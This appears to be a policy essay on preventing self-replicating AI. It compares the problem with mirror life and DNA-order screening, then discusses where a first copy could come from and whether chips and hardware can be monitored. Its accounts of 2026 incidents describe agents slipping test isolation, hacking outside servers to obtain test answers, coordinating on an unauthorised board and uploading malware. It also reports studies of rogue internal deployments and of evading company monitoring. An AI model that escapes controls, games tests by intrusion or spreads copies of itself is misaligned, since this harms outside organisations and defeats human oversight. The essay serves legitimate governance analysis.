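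The hardest disputes are over parts of a mirror cell that are useful in themselves. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drug manufacturing simpler but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome but could accept one that never went into a cell. A physical scientist at RAND is more cautious, arguing in Issues in Science and Technology that terrorists can't do the basic research themselves, so legitimate scientists must avoid doing it for them, even if that means giving up some useful medicine.

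Other critics doubt the danger or the timing. Nobody has tested whether immune systems would fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and some of the sugars they recognise already vary in handedness among species. Fady's organisation is promoting experiments that would study this without bringing anyone closer to a mirror cell. Gérard Escher, quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few narrow red lines to a framework that tries to anticipate every danger. Many officials think it is too early to act.

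It probably isn't too early to ban the final step in creating mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are few reliable warning signs, and that the first successful experiment could also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Waiting is the right policy when a mistake can be corrected afterwards. A ban would sacrifice almost nothing, because few people see much use for the organism. But it would also give limited protection, because once others had made all the parts, somebody who broke the ban would have little left to do.

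#### Decisions so far

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe have supported related projects. In 2025, several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror life, and participants at a biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

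The July 2026 US policy went further by prohibiting federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition appears in a footnote and doesn't mention the precursors that Adamala and colleagues wanted to stop. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网.

The same US policy bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". Eleven days later, Kalra and colleagues advised the United States to work with China on mirror life through open scientific collaboration, because an effort limited to allies could provoke the race it is meant to prevent. The policy makes such cooperation harder, though scientists can still share risk assessments without sharing grants.

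*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. The warning against creating it has achieved as much as could reasonably be hoped for in two years, and no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. That restraint will be tested when the remaining steps become cheap.

### Checking orders for DNA

Most people who want a long piece of DNA buy it from a company, as the horsepox team did. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping, a practice called gene-synthesis screening. It is attractive because a few hundred companies are much easier to supervise than every biologist in the world.

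Screening is still largely voluntary in the United States. An industry group says its members, who screen their orders, hold about 80% of the market, so a determined buyer has other options. A 2024 federal framework would have required government-funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, but the May 2025 executive order called for a new version. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a screening bill in January 2026.

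Tests have found weaknesses even among companies that take part. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered DNA for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent it. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft showed that screening software often missed toxins that AI tools had redesigned. Software updates then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but the makers of screening software will have to keep updating it as design tools get better.

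Screening also depends on knowing what to look for. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that advances in making and designing DNA undermine rules based on particular sequences or organisms. Mirror life is an example, because a mirror copy of a harmless gene would have a harmless-looking sequence. Suppliers would have to notice that the customer wanted mirror DNA, which is why Adamala and colleagues suggest tracking the building blocks.

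The nearest AI equivalents to a DNA supplier are the companies that rent out large GPUs and the websites that host model files. A cloud company can check its customers and, unlike a DNA company, can cut off a machine after delivery, but it usually can't tell from the outside what a customer's program is for. A hosting website knows which model it is handing over, but its check would have to work every time, because one person who downloads the model can pass on unlimited perfect copies, while someone who receives a tube of DNA still has to turn it into a live pathogen.

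### What a download doesn't need

Biological controls get much of their strength from the difficulty of building a dangerous organism. The work takes a laboratory, materials, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives someone a chance to notice or refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports an estimate that creating a mirror organism within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost about $3.8 billion. By contrast, someone who wants a model capable of copying itself can download one in an afternoon and run it on a single data-centre GPU.

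So it is already too late to keep today's self-copying models out of reach. A margin like the one proposed for mirror life could apply only to abilities that no public model has yet, such as reliably breaking into well-defended servers or hiding from their owners for months. Developers would have to test for those abilities before release and hold back any model that was getting close to them. They would have to guess how wide to make the margin, much as biologists are guessing about the mirror ribosome.

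In one respect, AI is easier to control than mirror bacteria would be. Its copies can run only on machines that somebody owns, whereas the bacteria could feed themselves in unmonitored soil.

Restraint on AI will be much harder to agree on, though. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) considers mirror bacteria a promising case for prevention partly because they appear to offer little benefit. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from agents that can install software, recover from errors and work for days without supervision, and an agent needs these abilities to copy itself.

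## Where could a first copy come from, and can each source be closed?

The first copy of a lineage could come from an accident at an AI company, from stolen weights, or from an agent that copies only its instructions and keeps renting a commercial model. It could also come from published weights, or from someone who launches it on purpose. AI companies can do a great deal about accidents, theft and agents that rent their models, but they can't take back a model that is already public.

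| Source | Who could cause it | Main safeguard | Can people undo a lapse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent gets out of its developer's systems | an AI company, by accident | isolated test systems and monitoring | often, if someone notices early |
| Stolen weights | spies, criminals or employees | limits on who can reach the weights | no |
| An agent copies only its instructions | anyone with an account | the model's owner can close the account | yes, unless the agent changes to an open-weight model |
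| Published weights | any developer that releases a capable model | testing and filtering before release | no |
| A deliberate launch | anyone with a capable model | criminal law and well-secured machines | only by removing every copy |

### Accidents at AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, when agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI describes this as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test. An unreleased research model did most of the work, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, found that the agents had coordinated over several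 days on an unauthorised message board.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found that three models had broken into systems at three organisations. The tests should have been offline, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

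In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The three original incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 in the company's first review. The rate per run is low, but AI companies carry out enough tests for rare accidents to happen several times a year.

As far as is known, none of these incidents involved self-replication. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent that worked on its assigned exercise for between 10 and 34 hours. The closest thing to spreading was a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, but it was ordinary malware and not a copy of the model.

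Some security experts think "rogue AI" is the wrong description of the Hugging Face break-in. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the break-in negligence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what their training had rewarded and the test environment's security was extremely lax.

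Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, because its models had kept describing the internet as a simulation, but it changed its mind after closer study. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

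Negligence explains how the agents reached the internet better than it explains why they kept going. It also doesn't make replication less of a worry, since a careless company can release a lineage of replicating AIs as easily as a malicious one can. Anthropic could easily have prevented its accidents with proper isolation. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

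An agent could also make unauthorised copies inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It did not find that any had done so. The companies could redact information or leave the study without public notice, so METR may have had incomplete information.

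According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a malicious Claude. The researcher thought that people would catch a rogue deployment within days, or weeks at most, and could reverse most of what it had done. Anthropic's best models performed close to chance at telling good plans for evading the company's monitoring from bad ones. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

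A company that finds a rogue deployment on its own servers can switch it off. In the ABC News article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, worries about an agent that rents computers elsewhere. Its developer could no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for the computers might not know it was there.

### Whether company rules cover replication

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework listing the model abilities that call for stronger safeguards. All three have loosened their treatment of self-replication. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model passes a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity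 or AI self-improvement, but lists self-replication only as a subject for research. Anthropic dropped self-replication from its thresholds in 2026.

One defence of these changes is that the remaining categories cover the most dangerous parts of replication. A model that could break into well-guarded servers should cross a cybersecurity threshold even if no one tests whether it can copy itself. But a test of hacking alone would have missed the improvement in Palisade's results, which came from better copying and installation.

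Anthropic has also weakened its promise about what it will do if it can't show that a model is safe enough. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own in that case. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A pause by Anthropic would do little about rivals' models if the rivals kept going, but it would still prevent accidents with Anthropic's own models.

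Anthropic now publishes regular assessments instead. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate section on self-replication, though a model that copied itself out of the company would be misaligned. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

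In October, METR published its review of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

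If models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken with each new generation. A November follow-up, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, and a threshold gives little protection if a company can cross it without realising.

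### Stolen weights

A spy agency, a criminal group or an employee could steal a closed model's weights. Companies try to prevent this by limiting who can access them. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access, according to Wiblin, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known protection of this kind, although theft matters less for models that a company publishes anyway.

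Two-person approval works well against one dishonest employee or one agent using that employee's account. If each approver wrongly accepted 1% of bad requests, and their mistakes were independent, only one bad request in 10,000 would get through. But the same convincing request could fool both approvers. Two-person approval also doesn't stop an intruder who bypasses the approval system.

A theft can't be reversed, because the company can't check that the thief has deleted every copy. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later, and takedown requests did not remove the copies people had already made. A government that stole a model might guard it more carefully, since publishing it would help its rivals too. That would lower the chance of an accidental release, but the government could still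 use the model in a cyberattack.

How much harm better security can prevent depends on what a thief could download for free. If public models were six months behind closed ones, stopping a theft would delay the thief's access to that level of ability by about six months. Defenders could use the time to fix the security flaws that the stronger model can exploit.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

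An agent can copy itself without copying its model. Many agents use the same commercial model over the internet and differ from one another in a few text files, which contain their instructions, personality and notes. For OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in early 2026, these files total about 50 kilobytes. Some researchers call an agent a personality self-replicator if it copies these files to another server and starts a second agent there using the same rented model.

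The weights file in most of Palisade's tests was more than two million times larger than the text files. On a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the weights would take more than a day to send. The text files would take 0.04 seconds, so nobody could count on noticing their transfer.

Such an agent replicates by Crawley and Tanaka's standard as long as each new agent can start others, though its copies are incomplete if a copy has to include the weights. Most of the copies in the Toronto worm experiment also relied on a model running elsewhere.

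An agent that runs on a model sold as a service is the easiest source to shut off, because every copy depends on the company selling access, which can close the account or block the requests. Hosting and payment companies can also cut the agent off. These companies would first have to recognise the agent, which is difficult when it looks like any other program that uses AI.

The copies also have to pay for the model and the server. In one test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could, and earned nothing in any of four runs. Better agents will presumably do better, but they'll compete with legitimate businesses that run equally good agents and can charge little more than the cost of computing. Without an income, a lineage would have to run on somebody else's account, where unexpected bills might reveal it.

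Closing accounts stops working if the agent can switch to an open-weight model. It could still use its instructions and notes, though it might become less capable. As open-weight models improve, switching will reduce its capability less.

### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the means to start a lineage, although somebody still has to run the model. The developer can't withdraw the weights once they are public. If Anthropic found that criminals had got around the safeguards on a closed model, it could change the safeguards for every user or retire the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

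The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays about the same, any ability that appears in a closed model will be free to download within months.

A developer can try to make an open-weight model safer by removing cyberattack material from its training data. But general skill at programming and problem-solving also helps with hacking, and the developer can't remove that skill without making the model less useful.

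Filtering a model's training data should be harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just making the model less likely to refuse. But a user can still train a downloaded model on new material. Safeguards in the software around a model are even weaker, since anyone running the model can leave them out.

#### Why releases add up

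Suppose that each year's new open-weight models lead to 0.1 escapes a year from then on. After ten years, there would be one escape a year and 5.5 in total. After thirty years, there would be three a year and 46.5 in total. The rate would rise because the old models would still be available, even if developers had become no more careless.

This calculation is too pessimistic if old models lose their ability to spread. A model that can break into computers in 2026 may fail against those of 2036, as old viruses fail against updated machines. But many devices never get updates, and people can give an old model newer tools and instructions. Defences would have to make old models harmless at least as fast as new ones appear just to stop the rate from rising.

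#### The case for openness

Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. Its staff first asked commercial models to analyse the records of the break-in, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which completed the analysis. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

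GLM-5.2 is also the model that spread across simulated Android devices in Zhou and Freeman's tests. Its lack of restrictions was useful to Hugging Face and would be just as useful to an attacker. AI companies could instead approve security teams in advance and give them less restricted versions of closed models. That would help large organisations more than a small hosting company that has never applied and has one weekend to respond.

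Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies and let outsiders study the risk. Much of the evidence on self-replication comes from experiments with open models. These benefits justify publishing most models, but they only weakly support publishing one that can spread across well-defended machines. Defenders can get much of the benefit from a slightly weaker model, and nobody can undo the release of the stronger one.

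### Deliberate launches

Some people would start a lineage out of curiosity, for profit or to make a point. In early 2026, an entrepreneur promoted a project called Automaton, whose agents were supposed to earn money and replicate. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that it was a bad idea. Whether or not the software worked as advertised, the project shows that some developers consider self-replication an attractive feature.

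Governments have a military reason to use self-spreading software. Stuxnet, a worm that investigators widely attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted Iranian nuclear equipment and had infected computers in many other countries by 2010. Its developers had set it to expire in June 2012. A government might trust a similar limit to control an AI agent, but an agent that can edit its own program might remove the limit, and a copy without it would outlast the rest.

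Most countries already make it a crime to break into other people's computers. These laws may deter a company or a student, but they do less to deter criminals who expect to avoid arrest, and nothing to stop a government acting in secret. An agent that pays for its own servers with honestly earned money may not be breaking these laws.

### Laws and red lines that name self-replication

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the few laws that mention self-replication. Its recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, list models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention. The binding part requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including open-weight models, to assess and reduce serious dangers.

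The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although officials can designate models below that threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that made a chain of copies in Palisade's experiment, would therefore reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens. Qwen3, an earlier generation, was trained on about 36 trillion. So a model that can copy itself can still fall below the threshold for the strictest rules.

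California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, includes a model evading the control of its developer or user in its definition of catastrophic risk, but does not mention self-replication. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but lets them decide how their frameworks address replication.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed a firmer rule. They met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI, under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.

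The Beijing statement is not binding, and it defines its limit by what a system can do. Developers had crossed that limit by 2026, when an open-weight model copied itself from machine to machine after a single instruction. A law could still forbid people from starting such copying without permission, or forbid the release of models that are much better at it. Enforcing either rule would require a way to detect copies on other people's machines.

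## Could the computers that copies would run on be monitored?

Governments could probably monitor large AI data centres after a few years of serious work. But a small copy may need only one graphics card, and nobody keeps a list of who owns those. The number of machines that could host a copy is also growing as small models improve.

### Why AI governance starts with chips

Building or running an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware (called "compute" in AI policy). Data and algorithms are information, so they are easy to copy and hard to control. Harack, Trager and colleagues build most of their proposals in *Verification for International AI Governance* around chips because chips are physical objects.

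A handful of mostly American firms design the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Large clusters of these chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need roughly 150 megawatts once cooling is included. Power companies notice a customer of that size, but they wouldn't notice a single H100, which draws less than a hair dryer.

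*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what people use them for. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The plan focuses on large training runs because it aims to stop anyone from training a superintelligent AI.

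### Keeping a register of chips

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is meant to be. If a lineage appeared in a data centre, officials could use the register to find out whom to call. The register would not show what anyone was running, and its record of a chip would be wrong as soon as somebody sold the chip without reporting the sale.

No government has a complete register of the computers that copies could run on. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees US export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after they leave the country.

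Smuggling suggests how many chips a register might miss. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet by one estimate smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. That total is very uncertain because investigators see only the schemes they catch. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes that were still open this year, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries.

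Starting a register late matters less if the stock of chips grows quickly. Suppose the world's total AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Ignoring smuggling and retired chips, a register that listed only new chips would cover about 60% of the total after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% after two. The unregistered chips could still run many copies of a replicating AI that needs one chip per copy.

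### Checking where a chip is

A register is more useful if officials can check its entries. The CSET team looked at physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation passed.

A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, however good its connection. A smuggler can't speed up the answer, and delaying it would only make the chip seem farther away.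 The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that companies could add location checks to chips through software alone, fairly cheaply and soon. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments could have working in about a year.

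In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to use it.

A critic in Tech Policy Press objects that a chip's location means little by itself, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is even stronger for self-replicating AI because, unlike smuggling, a lineage can spread without any chip being moved. Every chip in a data centre could pass its location check while running an unauthorised copy.

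### Checking who rents a machine

Cloud companies could require proof of identity from anyone who wants to rent a large GPU. This would help against an agent that earns or steals money and rents its own servers, because the agent would need a false or stolen identity unless a person was willing to act as the customer.

Companies already collect payment details, and some do more checks on large customers, but a small hosting firm may ask for very little. A lineage of copies can rent from whichever companies check least. Identity checks also don't stop a copy that has broken into a machine someone else is renting, because the customer on record is real and may not know the copy is there.

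According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. This would make an unlicensed cluster much harder to run, but a copy on a hijacked machine would be using the owner's licence.

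### Checking what a machine is doing

A cloud company can measure how much power a customer's chips draw, how full their memory is and how much data passes between them, all without reading the data. A big training run keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, so these measurements should usually reveal one. They are much less useful for finding a rogue copy, because a copy planning its next move does the same sort of arithmetic as a shop's customer-service chatbot, and the two may even be running the same open-weight model.

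Monitors would need to know which program is running, but customers don't want cloud companies or foreign inspectors reading their secrets. Confidential computing partly solves this problem. The chip runs software in a sealed area whose contents stay encrypted to everyone outside, including the owner of the building, and it issues a signed statement with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. An inspector can compare the fingerprint with a list of approved programs without seeing the customer's data. Nvidia has sold data-centre GPUs with a version of this feature for several years.

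Such a system could catch a rogue copy if chips ran only approved software. But programmers change their software constantly, so someone would have to approve a great many fingerprints. An approved agent could also misbehave without any change to its fingerprint. If nobody enforces a list of approved software, confidential computing makes monitoring harder, because a copy that rents a sealed machine is hidden even from the host.

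Harack and colleagues think countries could solve the monitoring problem for data centres. In one of their schemes, countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a jointly checked data centre that could process sensitive records without revealing them to either side. They judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. That forecast is more credible because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as developers being able to spread one training run over many small sites.

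Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about detecting and responding to AI emergencies, the category closest to catching a runaway lineage. They rate this as impossible to verify today and only "maybe" possible after the same five years. They expect verification to remain limited for AI in weapons, their example of mobile devices with sensitive uses. Until better hardware exists, they would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. That is feasible for a few hundred large sites but not for millions of homes.

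### American rules in late 2026

The United States is moving towards several of these tools, mainly to keep computing power from China.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way of detecting illegal diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of tampering or unauthorised use. This might cover a hijacked chip, but only if the exporter found out about it.

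*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, so inspections and pings are both optional, and that the bill's requirement could take up to a year to take effect. Inspections would be "periodic" but not necessarily random, which would give an owner time to move the evidence.

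The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Foster says Nvidia's representatives said privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but Fleet Intelligence and the IAPS and CSET findings make Foster's account easy to believe.

Congress could pass the bill within weeks by attaching it to the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

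Two other bills concern cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act, aimed at foreign companies that use restricted chips over the internet, has passed the House, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary.

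The Trump administration has introduced a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says it will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also formally cancels most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had said it would not enforce, including a control on exporting certain model weights.

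"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a cluster. But 700 copies of a small model, each on its own H100, would fall below the threshold even if their customer were Chinese. If the copies were on hijacked chips in Ohio, neither the rule nor the Chip Security Act would apply.

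### Training needs a cluster, but a copy doesn't

Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. These thresholds make sense for training because a developer who broke the ban would need a lot of chips for a long time, which gives inspectors a chance to find them.

Running a model takes far less computation. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces. The small Qwen model that copied itself across three continents has 27 billion parameters, so it performs about 54 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would need about 117 years to perform 10^22 operations and nearly 12,000 years to perform 10^24, and a lineage could do a great deal of damage long before then.

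Scher and colleagues also propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This is much stricter than anything in American law. Yet 16 H100s could host 16 copies of the small Qwen model, so a lineage could double four times in one legal, unmonitored room and then spread to another.

Chip monitoring would still limit what a lineage could do. The strongest models need several data-centre GPUs working together, and if officials watched those closely, a lineage might have to run on household devices. It would currently be slow on them, since even two million cheap devices match only a few dozen high-end chips. How long household devices remain this limiting depends on how quickly small models improve.

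### How soon frontier ability reaches a home computer

The research group Epoch AI finds that a single top gaming graphics card, which costs less than $2,500, can run models as capable as the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. At that pace, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 would reach home computers between June and December 2027. The delay is shorter if open-weight models of any size are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

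Compression helps AI models fit on a single graphics card. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of the usual sixteen shrinks a 27-billion-parameter model to about 14 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory.

Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. In Palisade's replication tests, the small Qwen model matched GPT-5.4 but was far behind Claude Opus 4.6, which gives some support to both a shorter delay and a longer one. Even if the delay were two years, a monitoring system that takes five years to build would be too late for models with today's abilities.

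### How much hardware is outside any register?

Epoch AI says that billions of people have access to models that can run on a personal computer. Nobody has counted the machines that could host a self-copying agent, but sales figures give a rough idea of the number.

| Hardware | Rough number in use | What it could host now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop graphics cards | 175 million | small models on most; a 27-billion-parameter model on perhaps 4 million |
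| Smartphones | 5 billion | very small models, slowly |
| Other connected devices, such as cameras and TV boxes | 20 billion | almost nothing alone; a larger model if many work together |

The figure for graphics cards assumes that people buy about 35 million a year and keep them for five years, and that about one in 50 has enough memory for the larger model. The figure for phones assumes that 1.2 billion are sold a year and that each lasts four years. Any of these numbers could easily be off by half, which wouldn't change the conclusion. Laptops with plenty of memory would add to the total.

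Phones are the largest group of fairly powerful machines, but they are poor hosts. Their operating systems restrict what a program can do in the background, and a phone that ran a model all day would get hot and drain its battery, so its owner would notice. TV boxes, by contrast, are always plugged in and often get no security updates. In Anthropic's device study, 15 TV boxes ran a model together, though very slowly.

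### How the number of machines to watch grows

Suppose a new open-weight model can do something dangerous that earlier ones couldn't, and the cheapest machine able to run it costs $2,500. About 4 million unregistered machines qualify. Each year, developers produce a smaller model with the same ability, so the price of the cheapest suitable machine halves. Cheap devices greatly outnumber expensive ones, so suppose that each halving triples the number that qualify. After t years, the number of machines to watch is

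4 million × 3^t

| Year | Cheapest suitable machine | Machines to watch | Share covered by a list made in year 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $2,500 | 4 million | 100% |
| 1 | $1,250 | 12 million | 33% |
| 2 | $625 | 36 million | 11% |
| 3 | $313 | 108 million | 4% |
| 4 | $156 | 324 million | 1% |
| 5 | $78 | 972 million | 0.4% |

If monitoring cost $10 per machine, the yearly bill would rise from $40 million to almost $10 billion over five years. If monitors missed 1% of machines, they would miss 40,000 in year 0 and nearly 10 million in year 5, which is more than enough to sustain a lineage. If hardware prices halved every two years instead, the same growth would take ten years, a useful delay, but the number of machines would still end up near a billion.

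As the number of suitable machines grew, copies would find hosts more easily, which would also raise the reproduction number. Palisade's researchers suspected that finding a host was the bottleneck. A copy choosing at random among about 25 billion connected devices would hit a suitable one roughly once in 6,000 tries in year 0 and once in 26 by year 5. Many of those machines would be well secured, and improved security might keep an ageing model out of them, but each copy would have far more chances to get into one.

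### If nobody can watch the machines

Governments could try to limit the models, make ordinary devices harder to take over, or watch the traffic between devices.

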